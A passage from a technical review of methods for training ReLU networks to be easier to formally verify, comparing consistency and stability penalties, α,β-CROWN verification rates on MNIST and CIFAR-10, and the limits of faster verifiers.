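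In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) replaced the bounds with an attack. At each training step, the attack searches for a nearby input that makes the hidden units behave as differently as possible from how they do on the original image. The loss penalises that difference and any change in the output probabilities. Ideally the penalty would count the ReLUs that switch state, but such a count has no useful gradient. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the units' inputs layer by layer using cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. This is only a rough substitute, since the lists (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) have a similarity of 0.9998 even though the second ReLU has switched off.

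The MNIST networks were trained at a radius of 0.3 and checked on 1,000 images with α,β-CROWN, with a limit of two minutes per image. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the output probabilities. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of images proved robust, the percentage of ReLUs that were stable, and the percentage accuracy under attack.

| Training | Small network, verified at 0.3 | Large network, verified at 0.2 |
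|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 29.4; 6.2; 93.1 | 2.3; 17.2; 96.1 |
| PGD adversarial training | 35.5; 40.7; 83.3 | 0.2; 10.0; 95.5 |
| Stability penalty | 7.0; 2.4; 89.3 | 1.5; 4.3; 96.0 |
| Consistency penalty | 60.1; 47.8; 91.3 | 46.3; 68.7; 96.0 |

All four versions of the large network have almost the same accuracy under attack, and their ordinary accuracy is between 99.0% and 99.3%, but the share of images for which the property was proved ranges from 0.2% to 46.3%. At a radius of 0.3, however, α,β-CROWN did not prove the property for any image, whichever method was used, even though the consistency penalty kept 52.5% of the ReLUs stable. The layer sizes imply about 48,000 ReLUs, so nearly 23,000 were still unstable.

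The comparison probably understates how well the older stability penalty works. Liu and colleagues report 7.0% proved for the small network, but in 2018 Xiao and colleagues reported 80.68% for a very similar network at the same radius and time limit. The $\ell_1$ penalty and pruning may account for much of the difference. The 2018 result is also better than the consistency penalty's 60.1% at this radius, though ordinary accuracy is 1.5 points lower. At radii of 0.1 and 0.2, the consistency penalty leads to more proofs.

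Liu and colleagues tuned four training methods to reach similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 2/255. For the largest network, at about 77% accuracy, α,β-CROWN verified 25.6% of 200 images with the consistency penalty and between 1.0% and 5.5% with the other three methods. Plain training reached 84.2% accuracy, but α,β-CROWN verified none of the images.

Increasing stability did not always increase the number of proofs. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, raising the weight of the consistency penalty from 3 to 9 increased the stable share from 61% to 74% and halved the verification time. But the proved share of 50 images went from 34% to 32%, and accuracy fell from 70% to 66%.

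Researchers can also modify a network after training to make it easier to verify. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023) do this in *VNN* and report prediction performance comparable to the original network's.

### Adding stability to a logic loss

The stability penalty depends on the input region but not on the formula, so in principle it can accompany any logic loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{logic}}+w\sum_j-\tanh(1+u_j\,l_j)$$

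Xiao and colleagues expected their techniques to help with other properties for the same reasons, but they tested only classification robustness.

Liu and colleagues' experiments with PGD adversarial training are suggestive because that training minimises the QLL loss for classification robustness at $p=1$. They added the consistency penalty for the first half of training and used adversarial training alone for the second. At a radius of 0.2, the proved share on the large MNIST network rose from 0.2% to 83.4%, while accuracy fell by 0.4 points. On the small network, the proved share fell from 86.7% to 76.7%, and accuracy fell by 3.9 points. The penalty seems to help when the verifier's main obstacle is running out of time, and to do harm when the verifier can already settle most cases.

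The unknown rate therefore indicates how much there is to gain from easier verification. In the 2026 comparison of logics, the unknown rate for QLL was 30.0% on MNIST classification robustness but only 5.9% on the "exactly one" dice property. Nearly all the failures on the dice property were refutations, which easier verification cannot fix.

A logic loss might also make a network sparser by itself. Suppose the true class's score is linear, $f(x)_c=w\cdot x+b$, and the specification requires it to be at least $\delta$. At the worst point of the cube, the QLL loss is

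$$\delta-f(\hat x)_c+\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

The last term is an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights. Xiao and colleagues make the same argument for adversarial training and found that it increases sparsity in real networks. But adversarial training alone left about 1,500 unstable ReLUs in their MNIST network, so a logic loss alone may well not be enough. With DL2, the term disappears whenever the loss is flat at the original image, so that the attack never moves away from it.

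An experiment could test the combination by training networks with and without a logic loss, and with and without stabilisation, on the same architecture and region. Adversarial training with ordinary cross-entropy would be a further control. The clothing/footwear property would be a good choice because many of its queries timed out with DL2 and STL. For each image, the researchers would record the verifier's result, its running time and the number of unstable ReLUs before any splitting. Stabilisation would be a gain if it turned unknowns into proofs without adding refutations. The $\ell_1$ penalty should have its own set of runs, since it accounted for most of the improvement in 2018. A first step that needs less computation would be to count unstable ReLUs in the existing logic-trained networks, because interval bounds are enough for an estimate.

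This approach suits small cubes around images better than the large regions used for controllers. A network whose ReLUs are all stable on a region is linear there. The region in ACAS Xu's property 2 includes intruders in every direction, and a linear function could hardly give sensible advice for all of them. The training program would have to split such a region first and encourage stability within each piece.

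### Are faster verifiers enough?

Verifiers have improved so much since 2018 that training networks to be easier to verify may seem unnecessary. The winner of the 2026 competition settled 94% of the main track, and on some small adversarially trained networks, the best verifiers proved robustness for nearly all the inputs that attacks failed to break. In Xu and colleagues' study, MN-BaB settled all 50 problems on both MNIST networks even after plain training, so stabilisation could only make verification faster.

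Competition results, however, are a weak guide to how verifiers perform on difficult networks. Xu and colleagues found that verifiers could solve 1,156 of the 1,288 problems from the 2022 competition within 30 seconds, nearly all of them with coarse bounds or a quick attack. Such problems hardly test the search over unstable ReLUs. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, did less well when it had to search harder. The version that Liu and colleagues used verified only 0.2% of images on their large adversarially trained network. In the 2026 competition report, α,β-CROWN also left 14.3% of images undecided for the wide, certifiably trained CIFAR-10 network.

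Verifier developers are also working on the bottleneck of unstable ReLUs. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) presents a verifier that fixes the state of some ReLUs and looks for others that become stable as a result, without changing the network. *SART* (2026) introduces a tighter way to represent unstable ReLUs. On five small MNIST networks, its incomplete version verified one to five more images out of 100 than an earlier method and took 32% to 45% less time. In the worst case, a verifier that is a thousand times faster can handle only ten more unstable ReLUs in the same time, whereas training can remove hundreds.

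For the small networks in the logic-loss experiments, a stronger verifier is still the sensible first step, because it requires no retraining and cannot reduce accuracy. Stability training is easier to justify for larger networks, where even the best verifiers time out on properties for which attacks find no counterexamples.
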